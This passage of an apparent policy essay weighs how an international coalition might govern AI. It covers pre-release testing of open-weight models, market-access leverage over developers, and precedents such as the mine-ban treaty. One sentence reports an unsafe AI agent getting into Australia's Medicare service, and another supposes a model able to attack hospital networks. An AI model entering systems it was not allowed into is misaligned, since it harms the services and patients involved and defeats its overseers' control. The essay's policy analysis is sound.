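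Under the nuclear treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and in return gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and help in using it. The September signatories promised something similar, since they want every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. But their promise has no budget, while China has at least specified a number of training places. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help developing countries build AI infrastructure.

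Poorer countries don't all agree with one another, though. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call.

### Models that anyone can download

All three systems of checking rely on somebody controlling the model, and nobody controls an open-weight model once it is released. If a developer publishes a model that proves good at attacking hospital networks, a regulator can withdraw the developer's licence and the other members can ban its products, but thousands of people will still have the file, some of them in countries that belong to no such organisation.

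A rule for these models therefore has to apply before release. Testers should examine the model without its safeguards, since users can remove them. If the model crosses a threshold in that test, the developer shouldn't publish the parameters, though it could still sell access through its own servers. The rule would bind only developers in member countries, and one developer elsewhere could undo it by publishing an equally capable model. China's absence therefore matters a great deal, because many of the leading open-weight developers are based there.

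A strict rule would also fall hardest on the countries that complain of gatekeeping. A university in Dhaka can run an open-weight model without asking an American company or the American government for permission. Altman told the Security Council that standards should work for both open and closed models, which is fair but does not resolve the difficulty.

An institution could still give its members time to prepare. Suppose open-weight models match the abilities of the best closed models about nine months later. When a closed model first completes a serious simulated attack on a hospital, the institution could convene its members and warn them that anyone may have the same ability within about nine months. Members could repair a lot of hospital software in that time. To give this warning, the institution would need honest test results from closed developers, but it would not need power over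 open ones.

### Can a coalition work without the two leading powers?

Governments that want to go ahead without the United States and China usually cite access to their markets as leverage. Suppose an American developer makes a gross profit of $10 billion a year, $2.5 billion of it from countries in the coalition. If the coalition requires tests and audits that cost $200 million, the developer will pay for them. If it requires a three-month delay to a release everywhere, and the developer expects to lose $4 billion to rivals as a result, the developer would lose less by leaving the coalition's markets. The threat of losing market access can therefore get developers to accept testing, disclosure and incident reporting, but probably not a pause.

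Keeping unsafe products off the Norwegian market also protects less than it seems to, because an unsafe agent can get into Norwegian computers without being sold in Norway. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare service was never on sale. To cover such cases, the coalition would have to make market access depend on how a company behaves everywhere, for instance on whether it monitors its internal agents and warns foreign victims. That demand is more intrusive, though not necessarily expensive.

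Companies can also withhold products from the coalition's market rather than comply with its standards. In 2024 Meta declined to release new models that could interpret images in the European Union, complaining of unpredictable regulation. A government can also retaliate on companies' behalf. In 2021, countries negotiating through the OECD agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large companies. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal when he returned to office. A few months later, after Congress had considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the deal's main provisions. Several members of an AI coalition would also depend on the United States for their defence.

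The sceptics also have a historical argument. The United States helped to found all three of the organisations that serve as models, and it is hard to find a body that checks compliance effectively in a field where the leading country stayed out.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a partial exception. It began without the United States, China or Russia, and more than 160 states eventually joined. The legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for decades, though it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Finland, Estonia and Latvia left the treaty around the end of 2025 because they feared Russia, and all three signed the September call the following year. The treaty changed the behaviour of a country that had rejected it, but it was less able to restrain its own members once they felt threatened. Governments that come to see AI as decisive in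 war could leave an AI agreement for the same reason.

Developing methods is a more modest goal, and the coalition is more likely to achieve it. Britain's institute has far more money for testing than the American one, and the International Network already links it to nine other members. If they produce a test that is cheap to run and hard to cheat, American companies may use it because their customers ask for the result, regardless of the White House's views on global governance. Testers would still need access to the newest models, and an American government can refuse that access.

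Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the whole effort is a distraction. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while Europe and the United States could already use their laws on AI, hacking and liability against the companies. He is right that they don't need to wait, but European fines won't help Kenya unless someone also tells Kenya what the regulators found.

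A coalition can also prepare rules for governments to adopt if they change their minds. Governments could agree on the nuclear notification convention so soon after Chernobyl partly because experts had already worked out much of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on reporting such accidents in January 1985, more than a year before the explosion.
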